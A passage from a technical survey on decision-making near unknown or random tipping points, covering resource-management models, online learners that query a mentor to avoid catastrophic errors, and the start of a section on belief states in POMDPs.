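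Some natural systems may give a warning of this sort. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* describes "critical slowing down", in which the forces that return a system to equilibrium get weaker as it approaches certain tipping points. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) expresses this with the equation

X_{t+1} = αX_t + ε_t,

where X is the deviation from equilibrium, ε is a new shock and α rises as the tipping point gets closer. At α = 0.5, only 0.1% of a shock is left after ten periods. At α = 0.95, 60% is left, so each disturbance lingers and an observer may notice.

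This works only if the system behaves differently near the threshold. The original cliff path did not, because the ground was firm right up to the edge. Even a real signal can be too unreliable to act on. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) studies the collapse of honey bee colonies, and cites earlier work on false alarms about sea ice and on random transitions that come without warning.

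### A resource that might collapse

Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, put both kinds of danger into one economic model. A manager controls a natural resource, such as a lake that supplies a town with water and also supports wildlife. The stock S grows back at a rate G(S), people extract it at a rate x, and so

dS/dt = G(S) − x.

Extraction brings a benefit Y(x) and costs C(S) per unit. A low stock also causes environmental damage D(S). The manager chooses x over time to maximise the total net benefit, discounted at rate r. If the ecosystem collapses, the manager incurs a one-off penalty ψ and is not allowed to reduce the stock any further.

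Tsur and Zemel find where the stock should come to rest with what they call the evolution function, L(S). (It has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant L.) It compares the cost and the profit of running the stock down by one more unit and then holding it there:

L(S) = −[C′(S)·G(S) + D′(S)] − [r − G′(S)]·[Y′(G(S)) − C(S)].

The first part is the extra cost per year, since extraction becomes more expensive and damage worsens as the stock falls. The second part is the immediate profit on the extra unit, converted into a yearly income. The conversion uses r − G′(S) instead of r because a lower stock grows back at a different rate. If L(S) is positive, the cost exceeds this income and the manager should let the stock grow; if it is negative, the manager should reduce the stock. Without any threat of collapse, the stock settles where L(S) = 0.

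A threshold at a known level is easy to deal with. If it lies below the level where L(S) = 0, the manager never lets the stock get near it. If it lies above, the manager lets the stock fall towards the threshold but never reach it. Neither case leads to collapse, so the size of ψ doesn't matter.

### Why ignorance gives an interval

Tsur and Zemel call a collapse "endogenous" if it happens as soon as the stock reaches a critical level S_c that the manager doesn't know. This is the walker's unknown edge. Let F(S) be the probability that S_c is at or below S, and let f be its density. If the stock has come down to S without a collapse, S_c must be lower still, and the probability of collapse per further unit of decline is

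h(S) = f(S)/F(S).

Lowering the stock by one more unit therefore brings an expected loss of h(S)·ψ, equivalent to losing r·h(S)·ψ every year. For a falling stock, the manager should look at the sign of L(S) + r·h(S)·ψ. (Tsur and Zemel multiply this by the probability that the plan reaches S, which doesn't affect the sign.) A stock that stays level or rises can't cause a collapse, so the manager should then look at L(S) alone.

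This leaves three possibilities at any stock:

- If L(S) is positive, the manager should let the stock grow, as they would without the threat.
- If L(S) + r·h(S)·ψ is negative, running the stock down is worthwhile despite the risk.
- If L(S) is zero or negative but L(S) + r·h(S)·ψ is zero or positive, the manager should stay put. Going down is too risky, and going up costs money without making anything safer.

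The last condition usually holds over an interval of stocks. The manager should therefore stop at once when starting inside this interval, and go to its nearest end when starting outside. The interval exists because the threat adds a penalty for each unit of decline but no reward for a unit of growth.

The argument assumes that the best plan never changes direction. Tsur and Zemel justify this by pointing out that if one would later want to come back up from some level in safety, it can't be best to take a risk to go below it.

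Lowering the level without a catastrophe doesn't change the plan either. In a version of the problem about groundwater and seawater, Tsur and Zemel (2002) note in *Endangered aquifers* that the original plan already covers what to do if nothing has happened yet. If the critical level is below the stopping point, the manager will never learn that stopping there was safe, or how much further down they could have gone.

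### Why randomness gives a single point

An "exogenous" collapse comes from outside conditions such as the weather or a disease. A low stock makes the ecosystem more vulnerable, but the collapse can happen at any level, including levels that were harmless before. The hazard h(S) is now a probability per unit of time, and the probability of getting through t years is

exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(S_τ) dτ).

Suppose the manager holds the stock at S for good. The collapse then comes after a random wait, and a penalty ψ at that time is worth ψ·h/(r + h) today, on average. What matters for the resting point is how this expected loss changes with the stock. Taking its slope and multiplying by r to get a yearly amount gives

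L_ex(S) = L(S) − ψ·r²·h′(S)/(r + h(S))².

If a larger stock is safer, h′(S) is negative and the last term is positive, so the manager keeps more of the resource than they would without the threat. The same formula applies whether the stock is rising or falling. A unit of growth reduces the hazard by about as much as a unit of decline increases it, so there is no interval of resting points. If L_ex(S) crosses zero once, the stock moves to a single resting point from any starting level.

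### The same hazard read in two ways

Suppose L(S) = 40 − S, so the stock would settle at 40 without any threat. Let r = 0.05 per year and ψ = 24,000, and let the hazard be 1/S.

If the hazard is 1/S per unit of stock lost, the critical level is a fixed unknown, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the current stock. The upper end of the interval is where

40 − S + 0.05 × 24,000/S = 40 − S + 1,200/S = 0,

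which gives S = 60. The manager should stay put anywhere between 40 and 60.

If the hazard is 1/S per year, then h′(S) = −1/S², and the resting point is where

40 − S + 60/(1 + 0.05S)² = 0,

which gives S ≈ 45.6.

| Starting stock | Best plan with an unknown threshold | Best plan with a random hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Grow to 40 | Grow to 45.6 |
| 50 | Stay at 50 | Fall to 45.6 |
| 80 | Fall towards 60 | Fall to 45.6 |

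Whether an unknown threshold or a random hazard calls for more caution depends on the starting stock. A manager who starts at 80 should keep much more of the resource if the threshold is unknown, but one who starts at 20 should build up a larger stock if the hazard is random.

At a stock of 50, a manager who plans to use up one more unit over the next year faces a risk of about 2%, whether the danger is an unknown threshold or a random hazard. Staying at 50 avoids the risk completely if the danger is an unknown threshold, but a random hazard would still bring a 2% risk every year. Even at 45.6, the best level at which to hold the stock under a random hazard, the probability of a collapse within 50 years is about two in three.

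The manager who goes from 80 to 60 faces an assessed risk of 25%, because a quarter of the possible thresholds below 80 lie between 60 and 80. The actual outcome is already settled, as it is for the still-day walker.

The stopping point also depends on the prior. If the manager thought high thresholds more plausible, with F(S) proportional to S², the hazard would double to 2/S and the interval would extend to about 73. Two managers with different priors could therefore stop at 60 and 73 on the same lake. They would still agree that a level they have already visited is safe to stay at, because that depends only on the threshold being fixed.

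The word "hazard" can obscure the difference between random and unknown tipping points. *The Economics of Tipping Points*, by Li, Crépin and Lindahl, reviews work that uses hazard rates for both. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, warn that the choice between the two approaches looks innocuous but greatly changes what survival means. With an unknown threshold, survivors know that they have avoided the catastrophe so far. With the usual random hazard, the catastrophe will eventually happen, and the manager can only delay it or reduce its damage.

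### When a threat makes haste worthwhile

A random hazard changes the resting point only through its slope, h′(S). If the lake has a 2% chance of collapse every year at any stock, h′(S) is zero and the manager should let the stock settle at 40, as if there were no threat. This holds however large ψ is, because the stock doesn't affect the risk. But for an unknown threshold, a constant hazard of 2% per unit of stock adds 0.05 × 0.02 × 24,000 = 24 to L(S), so the interval runs from 40 to 64.

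The resting point also depends on whether the damage can be repaired. If someone can restore the ecosystem at a cost of ψ each time it collapses, the manager must allow for paying repeatedly. In the example, Tsur and Zemel's formula for this case raises the resting point from 45.6 to about 49.7.

Some threats favour faster extraction. Clarke and Reed (1994) studied an irreversible catastrophe whose risk never falls as pollution rises in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*. Tsur and Zemel credit them with finding that such a threat can make people less careful. *Endangered aquifers* reaches the same result for an aquifer that becomes worthless after the event, if the hazard is constant. The penalty is then the whole remaining value of the resource rather than a fixed ψ, so a manager who has saved more water has more to lose.

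To see the size of the effect, suppose each extra unit of stock adds 200 to the value of the resource, and r and h are both 0.05 per year. The threat then subtracts

200 × r·h/(r + h) = 5

from L(S), and the resting point falls from 40 to 35.

Tsur and Zemel (2015), in *The management of fragile resources*, explain that a random hazard has two opposing effects on how fast a manager exploits a resource. The hazard rate h raises the discount rate from r to r + h, so future benefits count for less and the manager exploits the resource faster. But if conserving the resource lowers h, the manager also has a reason to slow down. Which effect is stronger depends on how steeply the hazard changes with the stock.

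A catastrophe that ends all future benefits can justify faster use of a resource. This recommendation assumes that the hazard is random and that catastrophe matters only because it ends those benefits. The second assumption is reasonable for a single aquifer but much less so when lives are at stake. Tsur and Zemel (1998), in *Resource exploitation under environmental uncertainty*, found that unknown thresholds always call for more conservation, while random events are sure to do so only if the damage is reversible.

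Later work on regime shifts, in which a system changes abruptly but keeps some of its value, mostly supports caution. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* compares two kinds of shift, a collapse of the stock and a change in how the system works, both when management affects the probability of the shift and when it doesn't. The effect on policy is ambiguous only when management affects the probability of a stock collapse. When management affects the probability of a change in how the system works, the best policy is precautionary.

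In de Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, the shift makes pollution more harmful from a random date onwards. The threat lowers the best level of emissions from the start. If the hazard rises steeply with pollution, emissions should be even lower before the shift than they would be after it, because only before the shift can restraint still prevent it. (They call this uncertainty "endogenous" because emissions affect the hazard, but Tsur and Zemel would class the event as exogenous.)

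### When staying put is not safe

A manager facing an unknown threshold can stop safely only if crossing the threshold has an immediate, visible effect and the stock stays where the manager puts it. Recent models drop these assumptions.

Liski and Salanié drop the first assumption. Their stock Q is something like pollution, so the danger lies at higher levels of Q. Crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe, which occurs after a random delay. Their example is the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the point beyond which it will melt. They define the "legacy" π as the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet.

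Suppose pollution rose suddenly to a new record, with a 20% probability of having crossed the threshold, and has stayed level since. If the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years, then after t years without a catastrophe the legacy is

π = 0.2·e^(−t/10) / (0.8 + 0.2·e^(−t/10)).

The risk falls from 20% at first to 8% after ten years and 1% after thirty. Two countries with the same pollution and the same record high can therefore face different risks, because one reached that high more recently.

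The legacy also affects where to stop. Let m(Q) be the net gain from a slight increase in the stock, D(Q) the loss if the catastrophe strikes at Q, h(Q) the hazard per unit of further increase and λ the rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives. When it is best to explore first and then stop for good, the stopping point satisfies

m(Q) = [λ/(λ + r)] × [(1 − π)·h(Q)·D(Q) + π·D′(Q)].

The first term in the second bracket is the danger of triggering a catastrophe, which matters only if nobody has triggered one yet. The second term is the danger of worsening a catastrophe that is already on its way. With π = 0 this is the rule for an unknown threshold, and with π = 1 it is the rule for a random event that nobody can prevent.

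A larger legacy can push the decision either way. In one of Liski and Salanié's pandemic simulations, the planner cares a lot about economic output and can do little to soften a breakdown of the health system. If the legacy is zero, the planner stops the growth of infections at a level of 50. As the legacy approaches 1, the planner becomes fatalistic, much like the manager of the doomed aquifer, and the stopping level rises towards 110.

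In a second simulation, the planner cares more about preventing deaths, and a breakdown does much less harm when infections are low. The planner imposes a complete lockdown, waits for the legacy to shrink, and then lets infections climb back to the starting level of 230. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer. In other cases, the planner may stop experimenting for a while and later go beyond the old record, which cannot happen in Tsur and Zemel's model because the planner learns nothing by waiting.

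An unknown threshold can also lead to a random hazard. In the model of Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, passing the threshold raises the rate of catastrophe from zero to a constant Δ, but nobody notices. In one case the threshold is either already behind the decision-maker, with probability q, or at a known distance ahead. The probability that it is already behind, after surviving for t years, is

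q·e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q·e^(−Δt)).

With q = 0.9 and Δ = 1 per year, the probability that the threshold has already been crossed falls from 90% to about 6% after five years of survival. The decision-maker gradually gets good news, like the walker who slowly learns that a ledge is not in a wind gap, but here the news calls for more care. At first the decision-maker thinks the threshold has probably been crossed and acts at a level of about 1.85, close to the 2 that would be best if the future didn't matter. Someone who knew that the threshold was still ahead would start at only 0.59. After about five years of survival, the uncertain decision-maker becomes the more cautious of the two, because there now seems to be a threshold left to avoid.

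*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) combines an unknown threshold with reserves that fluctuate randomly. The manager must track both the current reserves and the lowest level they have reached. If the record low is 50 and the reserves stand at 55, there is no immediate danger. But stopping extraction at 50 isn't safe, because a dry spell could still take the reserves to a new low. In the simplest case, the best policy is to let the reserves grow to a certain level above the record low before extracting more.

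Décamps and colleagues also find a case in which step size matters even when there is no warning. A manager may want to extract a large amount at once, but this could go far past the threshold and leave smaller reserves than necessary. Extracting very fast but continuously is better, because the manager can stop as soon as the system tips. This doesn't prevent tipping, so it helps only if the remaining reserves are worth something after the system tips.

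Quick detection is valuable when nobody can see the shift directly. *Quickest Detection of Ecological Regimes for Natural Resource Management* (Deopa and Rinaldo, 2020) develops a method that minimises the delay in detecting a regime change. For a catastrophe in the sense used here, such a signal is useful only if it comes before the irreversible harm, as it could in the years between the start of a melt and the flood.

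Combining randomness and ignorance can have effects that neither has alone. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, describe models by Saphores and by Brozović and Schlenker in which a randomly varying stock also faces extinction or an abrupt change. More random variation makes the best policy more cautious when the variation is small, but less cautious when it is already large, because caution then requires the same sacrifice but reduces the risk less. Zemel later confirmed mathematically that this reversal requires both sources and that either source alone favours conservation.

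## Average-case and worst-case guarantees for learners that cannot afford a mistake

Unlike the resource managers in the last section, who could choose where to go next and when to stop, a learning algorithm usually has to deal with whatever case comes in. Computer scientists have proved many guarantees for such algorithms, which differ in what they average over. A worst-case guarantee holds in every world that the assumptions allow, while a prior-averaged guarantee holds only on average over worlds drawn from a stated prior, so it may not hold in the particular world the learner is in.

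### Learning a threshold one patient at a time

In each round of online learning, the learner sees an input, predicts its label and then finds out the correct label. Regret is the number of wrong predictions, or mistakes, minus the number that the best single rule from some class would have made on the same inputs. If one rule in the class gets every label right, regret equals the number of mistakes.

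Suppose the input x is the level of some substance in a patient's blood, on a scale from 0 to 1. Patients with levels below a threshold θ need drug A, and all others need drug B. The learner knows the rule has this form but doesn't know θ.

Two numbers describe how hard a class of rules is to learn. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can give a single patient either drug, but no threshold gives B to the patient with the lower level and A to the one with the higher level. The Littlestone dimension involves an adversary, an imaginary opponent who picks each case after seeing what the learner did before. It is the largest number of mistakes that the adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some rule in the class still fits all the labels. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2024) explain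 in *Smoothed Online Classification can be Harder than Batch Classification* that, when there are only two labels, a class is learnable from a batch of independent examples if its VC dimension is finite, and against an adversary if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

Thresholds have an infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary can send the first patient at 0.5 and flip a coin for the label. If the label is A, θ must be above 0.5 and the next patient comes at 0.75. If it is B, the next one comes at 0.25. The adversary keeps picking the middle of the region where θ could still be. A single threshold fits all the labels, but each label is a coin flip, so no learner can expect fewer than T/2 mistakes in T rounds, or 500,000 in a million.

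Now suppose that somebody fixes all T inputs in advance and θ comes from a prior that the learner knows. The inputs cut the scale into at most T + 1 pieces, and the labels depend only on which piece contains θ. The entropy of the whole list of labels is therefore at most log₂(T + 1) bits. Let q_t be the probability of the less likely label in round t, given the labels so far. A learner who predicts the more likely label errs with probability q_t. The entropy of that label, h(q_t), is at least 2q_t bits, and the entropies of successive labels add up to the entropy of the list. So

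expected mistakes = Σ E[q_t] ≤ ½ Σ E[h(q_t)] ≤ ½ log₂(T + 1).

For a million rounds this is about 10. The bound is tight, because no learner can do better when θ is uniform and the inputs come in the order 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 3/8 and so on.

Ten mistakes in a million would be very good for a spam filter, but a learner whose first mistake is fatal has to make none. For about a million inputs in the order just described, the probability of making no mistakes is 1 in 2²⁰, or roughly one in a million. Even a guarantee of at most one mistake can be useless to such a learner. If the patients' levels rise steadily from 0 to 1, a learner who predicts A until the first B never makes more than one mistake, but will almost certainly make one when the first B arrives.

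### A guarantee for every prior

Requiring one algorithm to meet a bound on average under every prior is the same as requiring it to meet the bound in the worst case. A prior can put all its probability on a single world, so the algorithm must meet the bound in every world. Conversely, an algorithm that meets the bound in every world also meets it on average under any prior, because an average can't exceed the worst case.

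The minimax theorem from game theory strengthens this link. If each prior has an algorithm that meets the bound, even one designed just for that prior, then under some technical conditions a single algorithm meets the bound in every world. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, prove a version for learners who face an adversary. The best achievable worst-case regret equals the regret under the least favourable probability distribution over whole sequences of cases, even if the learner knows that distribution.

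This is consistent with the bound of 10, which holds for every prior over θ but assumes a fixed list of inputs. In a distribution over whole sequences, each input can depend on earlier labels. If θ is uniform and the next patient always comes from the middle of the remaining region, every label is again a fair coin flip, and even a learner who knows all this expects 500,000 mistakes. So the priors have to cover everything that can vary, including how the patients arrive.

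Smoothed inputs are a middle ground between a fixed list and an all-powerful adversary. An input is σ-smooth if no region of the scale has more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a range from independent draws at σ = 1 to a fully adversarial choice as σ approaches 0. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) explains that smoothness helps with thresholds because the adversary needs ever more precision to keep hitting the shrinking region around θ. At σ = 0.01, a region covering one millionth of the scale receives the next patient with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

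Very little smoothing is enough. Rakhlin and colleagues let the adversary pick each input and then add uniform noise of total width γ. They bound the regret for thresholds by

2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

For a million rounds and γ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 11,800, compared with 500,000 without noise. With γ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it rises to only about 23,900. Similar results hold for any class with two labels and a finite VC dimension, though Raman and colleagues show that they can fail when the number of possible labels is unlimited.

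Here the distribution of arriving patients is smooth, but the threshold is still sharp and the wrong drug is as dangerous as before. Smoothing only makes it rare for a patient to fall where the learner is unsure. The learner can still make thousands of mistakes, which is too many if one is fatal.

### A mentor, and payoffs that are probabilities

In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues change both the goal and the kind of help available. In each round the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do for the current input. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run. Regret now compares two such products:

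R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, learner's action).

The usual standard, that average regret per round goes to zero, is too weak here. An extra one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round adds up to a 63% probability of catastrophe over a million rounds. The paper therefore requires total regret to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The share of rounds in which the learner asks for help must also go to zero, since otherwise it could ask every time.

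Low regret only means that the learner is nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

The learner also relies on the assumption from the first section about reusing the mentor's advice, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action at x, then

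|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. The left side is the change in safety at x from using the advice given for x′.

This follows from Lipschitz continuity if the mentor always picks the safest action, although the constant doubles. Moving from x to x′ changes the payoff of the borrowed action by at most L times the distance. At x′, that action is at least as safe as the one the mentor would choose at x. Moving back to x changes the payoff of the mentor's choice at x by at most the same amount.

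Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds with queries goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, even with independent uniform inputs. In their proof, they divide the scale into many equal sections and flip a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right. The right action is perfectly safe throughout the section, while the wrong one is safe at the edges but has a payoff that dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, where f is the number of sections. Because each section has its own coin flip, advice about one doesn't help the learner choose in another.

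With L = 1, a million rounds and 100 queries, the proof would use about 10,000 sections. The learner has to guess in at least 99% of them, so it makes roughly 495,000 errors. Each error adds a catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but together they leave the learner with about a 4 in a million probability of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

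### Making errors cheap

The construction needs a mentor whose policy can switch back and forth without limit. The main positive result in the 2024 paper rules this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class, and that either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth.

The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard method that assigns a weight to each policy in a finite set of candidates and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. The learner usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks the mentor in a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, and also whenever the mentor has not chosen the policy's proposed action for any sufficiently similar input.

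Hedge keeps the number of errors low, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each error. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the learner asks about any input whose nearest supporting example is more than 0.0001 away. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it makes about 100 errors, each adding at most 0.0001·L to the risk. The difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the differences between their corresponding factors, provided each factor in one product is at least as large as its counterpart in the other. So the total regret is on the order of 1% for L = 1. The learner asks in about 100,000 rounds.

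The number of rounds needed to reduce the regret bound rises steeply with the number of dimensions n. The bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), again ignoring a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds in one dimension and about two million times as many in ten.

Thresholds have an infinite Littlestone dimension, so this result covers them only if the inputs are smooth. Plaut and colleagues handle adversarial inputs with another algorithm (their Algorithm 4), which works when the inputs are one-dimensional and the mentor's policy has at most K segments. A threshold policy has two segments, one for each drug.

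The algorithm divides the scale into buckets of length 1/g. It asks about the first patient in each bucket and gives the same drug to later patients there. After T/g patients, it splits the bucket in half. The half that contains the earlier query keeps that answer, and the learner asks again only in the other half. Errors can happen only in buckets where the mentor's policy switches, each bucket serves at most about T/g patients before it splits, and each error costs at most L times the length of the bucket. For each switch, the total cost is therefore at most

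(T/g) × (L/g) × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2LT/g².

This gives a regret of at most 2LKT/g², whatever order the patients arrive in. With g = T^0.75, the bound becomes 2LK/√T. For L = 1, K = 2 and a million patients, the regret is at most 0.4%. The learner starts with about 31,600 buckets and asks at most about 158,000 times.

So a class that is hopeless in ordinary online learning becomes manageable with a mentor, and the algorithm doesn't need to know L. But the guarantee becomes useless when L is too large, so a smooth risk curve can still be too steep for it. For a million patients, the bound reaches 100% at L = 250.

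### When any error is fatal

Both algorithms make errors and rely on local generalization to limit the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues construct a problem without that assumption, in which the payoff is 1 if the learner's action matches the mentor's and 0 otherwise, so a single error is a certain catastrophe. The inputs are independent and uniform, and the mentor takes one action inside a hidden interval and another everywhere else. Although this class has finite VC dimension, the worst-case regret goes to 1 for any learner whose share of queries goes to zero.

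The proof again divides the scale into sections, but now picks one at random to be the hidden interval. Suppose drug B is right only in that section, and the learner can ask 10,000 times in a million rounds. With about 100,000 sections, it has at most a 10% chance of asking in the right one. Around ten patients will have levels in that section, and the chance that none do is about 0.005%. If the learner has not found the section, it will either wrongly give one of these patients drug A or try drug B in a section it has not asked about, which has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being the right one. So it fails about 90% of the time.

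This 90% is an average over a uniform prior for the hidden section. At least one section must be as bad as the average, so the worst-case result follows. Settling for a prior-averaged guarantee does not help, because the learner fails on average even if it knows the prior.

However, the prior in the proof changes with T, since longer runs use narrower sections. With one fixed prior over intervals of positive length, the learner could ask about the first √T patients, which would almost certainly reveal the interval if T is large enough, and then ask only near its two ends. Both the risk and the share of queries would go to zero as T grows. But for any given T, some intervals are so narrow that the learner would probably miss them.

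This problem can't arise with a single threshold. If a patient at 0.3 needed drug A and a patient at 0.6 needed drug B, then everyone below 0.3 needs A and everyone above 0.6 needs B. The learner can therefore ask only about patients between the highest known A and the lowest known B, and it will never make an error, however sharp the threshold is.

With independent uniform inputs, this takes very few queries. After t − 1 patients, the gap between the nearest levels on either side of θ has an expected length of less than 2/t when t is at least 2. That is also a limit on the probability that the next patient lands in the gap. The learner always asks about the first patient, so the expected number of queries is less than

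1 + 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T),

which is about 27.8 for a million patients. This holds for every θ, so nobody needs a prior for the threshold. The only average is over the arrival of patients, and safety doesn't depend on that average at all. If the patients are not really uniform, the learner may have to ask more often, but it still makes no errors.

### Inputs that creep upwards

Now suppose the levels rise slowly, perhaps because local pollution is getting worse. The first of a million patients has a level of 0.000001, the next 0.000002, and so on up to 1. The learner uses the bucket algorithm with g = T^0.75, so each bucket covers about 32 patients, and the learner asks about the first patient in each bucket.

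In a gentle world, the wrong drug is only slightly risky near θ. Each patient's tolerance for it varies randomly between 0 and 1, and a patient given the wrong drug dies if their distance from θ exceeds their tolerance. The wrong drug then kills a patient at x with probability |x − θ|, so local generalization holds with L = 1. The learner makes at most about 31 errors, all in the bucket that contains θ and at distances of up to 31 millionths from θ. Together they add a risk of at most 0.05%, well within the guaranteed 0.4%.

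In a sharp world, the wrong drug always kills, and θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The learner asks about the same patients and gives the same drugs as before, but it now avoids a death only if θ falls in the step just before a patient it asks about, which happens about 3% of the time. In the other 97% of cases, it gives drug A to the first patient who needs B, and that patient dies with probability 1 instead of L times a few millionths.

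The contrast grows with longer runs. With T = 10¹² and g = T^0.75 again, the guaranteed regret in the gentle world falls to 0.0004%, but the probability of failure in the sharp world rises to 99.9%.

Other algorithms can't avoid this problem. Each step up the scale has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing θ, so the risk is at least the share of steps at which the learner would act without asking. To reduce the risk to 1%, the learner must be one that would ask at 99% of steps until it finds the switch. As with the walker in the fog, making the steps smaller doesn't reduce the total risk.

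| Patients' levels | Danger of the wrong drug | When the learner asks | Queries in a million rounds | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, uniform | Always fatal | Between known labels | Under 28 expected | 0 |
| Creeping upwards | Grows with distance from θ, L = 1 | Once per bucket | About 31,600 | At most 0.4% |
| Creeping upwards | Always fatal, θ uniform | Once per bucket | About 31,600 if it survives | About 97% |
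| Creeping upwards | Always fatal, θ uniform | Between known labels | About 500,000 expected | 0 |

The cautious rule in the first and last rows makes no errors in either case, but how much help it needs depends on how the patients arrive.

### Chance or assessed risk?

In the gentle world, the payoff is a probability, because each patient's tolerance is a new random draw, like the gusts on the windy day. In the sharp world, the payoff for a given θ jumps between 0 and 1 at θ, so no finite L satisfies local generalization.

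Reading the payoff as an assessed risk doesn't restore the guarantee of 0.4%, even on average over a uniform prior on θ. Under this prior, the advice given for x′ is wrong at x exactly when θ lies between them, which has probability |x − x′|. The average loss from reusing advice is therefore L·|x − x′| with L = 1, as the assumption seems to require, but the learner still fails 97% of the time.

The guarantee fails because its proof requires the inequality to hold in one world with one mentor policy. In such a world, errors can happen only in the bucket that contains θ. Averaging over θ gives nearly every round in every bucket a small loss. In the creeping run these losses add up to about 15, which gives no useful bound on a probability. Multiplying the averaged payoffs also fails, because it treats a million rounds with the same θ as if each had its own θ. It would put the probability of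 survival at about 2 in 10 million instead of 3%.

Updating the assessed risk after every safe round would make the product correctly give 3%, but local generalization would fail again. Suppose θ lies between the last patient and the next one. The learner's beliefs still strongly favour drug A for the next patient, but the better-informed mentor would choose B. Under those beliefs, the mentor's choice is almost certain to kill the patient, while reusing the previous advice is almost perfectly safe. The two payoffs therefore differ by nearly 1, although the patients are only a millionth apart.

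The learner never observes its payoffs, so it can't use them to tell which kind of world it is in. Plaut and colleagues consider it a strength that their results therefore hold simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization. But the learner also behaves the same way when local generalization fails.

### Irreversible states and learning without a mentor

In the 2024 model, the learner only has to avoid catastrophe. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues also want it to earn a high reward in an environment where its actions determine which states it reaches. There can be infinitely many states, some may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the environment.

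The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever, and without help the learner can only guess which is which. Some earlier work avoided the problem by comparing the learner with a reference policy only on the states that the learner had reached. A learner that entered Hell then counted as successful, because nothing it did afterwards could make any difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the learner with a mentor who follows their own path from the same starting state, so entering Hell counts against the learner.

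The proof starts with any suitable algorithm for ordinary online learning and adapts it to learn only from the rounds in which it queries the mentor. The learner then also queries in unfamiliar states, which makes it avoid catastrophe in the sense of the 2024 paper. The last step leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that any learner guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor in these environments. Both the average regret per round and the share of rounds with queries go to zero.

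On its own, a guarantee about average reward is weaker than one about survival. If the reward per round is bounded, a disaster in the last √T rounds lowers the total by at most an amount proportional to √T, which hardly affects the average. But if an early disaster would ruin a fixed share of the run, the guarantee forces the extra risk of one to zero. It still requires local generalization, so a sharp threshold causes the same trouble as before.

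Liaw and Plaut's learner has no mentor. For each input, it can abstain and receive a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The average reward for committing is positive at the origin and has Lipschitz constant L.

They first show that the learner has to be cautious. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, then for some reward function, any learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms would fail in this way because they begin by trying every action once.

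But caution can't help if every input is far away. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L = 1 and all inputs lie at distance 1,000. Committing is equally likely to earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. A learner that commits even once risks losing 999, while one that never commits risks missing out on 1,000. Either way, the expected regret is at least about 500, or half a unit per round.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero when the inputs are independent draws from any fixed distribution. It commits only within a trusted region around the origin, and only where the evidence so far does not show that committing is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs, because a larger loss can be averaged over more steps. As with the mentor algorithms, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

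This learner makes mistakes in order to learn, and the Lipschitz assumption limits how bad they can be. Because the learner observes the reward, with random noise, each time it commits, the smooth function must describe the true average reward at each input. A smooth assessment of the risk would not be enough. If the reward fell from 1 to minus a million at a sharp threshold inside the trusted region, the first commitment beyond that threshold could lose more than the rest of the run could gain.

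## Judging safety from beliefs when the state is hidden

In the last section, the learner was given each patient's exact blood levels and only had to work out what to do. A robot often doesn't know exactly where it is or how full the bottle in its gripper is, so it has to judge the danger from noisy measurements.

### From observations to a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes this situation. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a and a set of observations o. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent never sees the state itself, only an observation o, which it receives with probability O(o | s′).

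What it can keep is a belief state b, its probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has done and observed. After each action and observation, the new belief is

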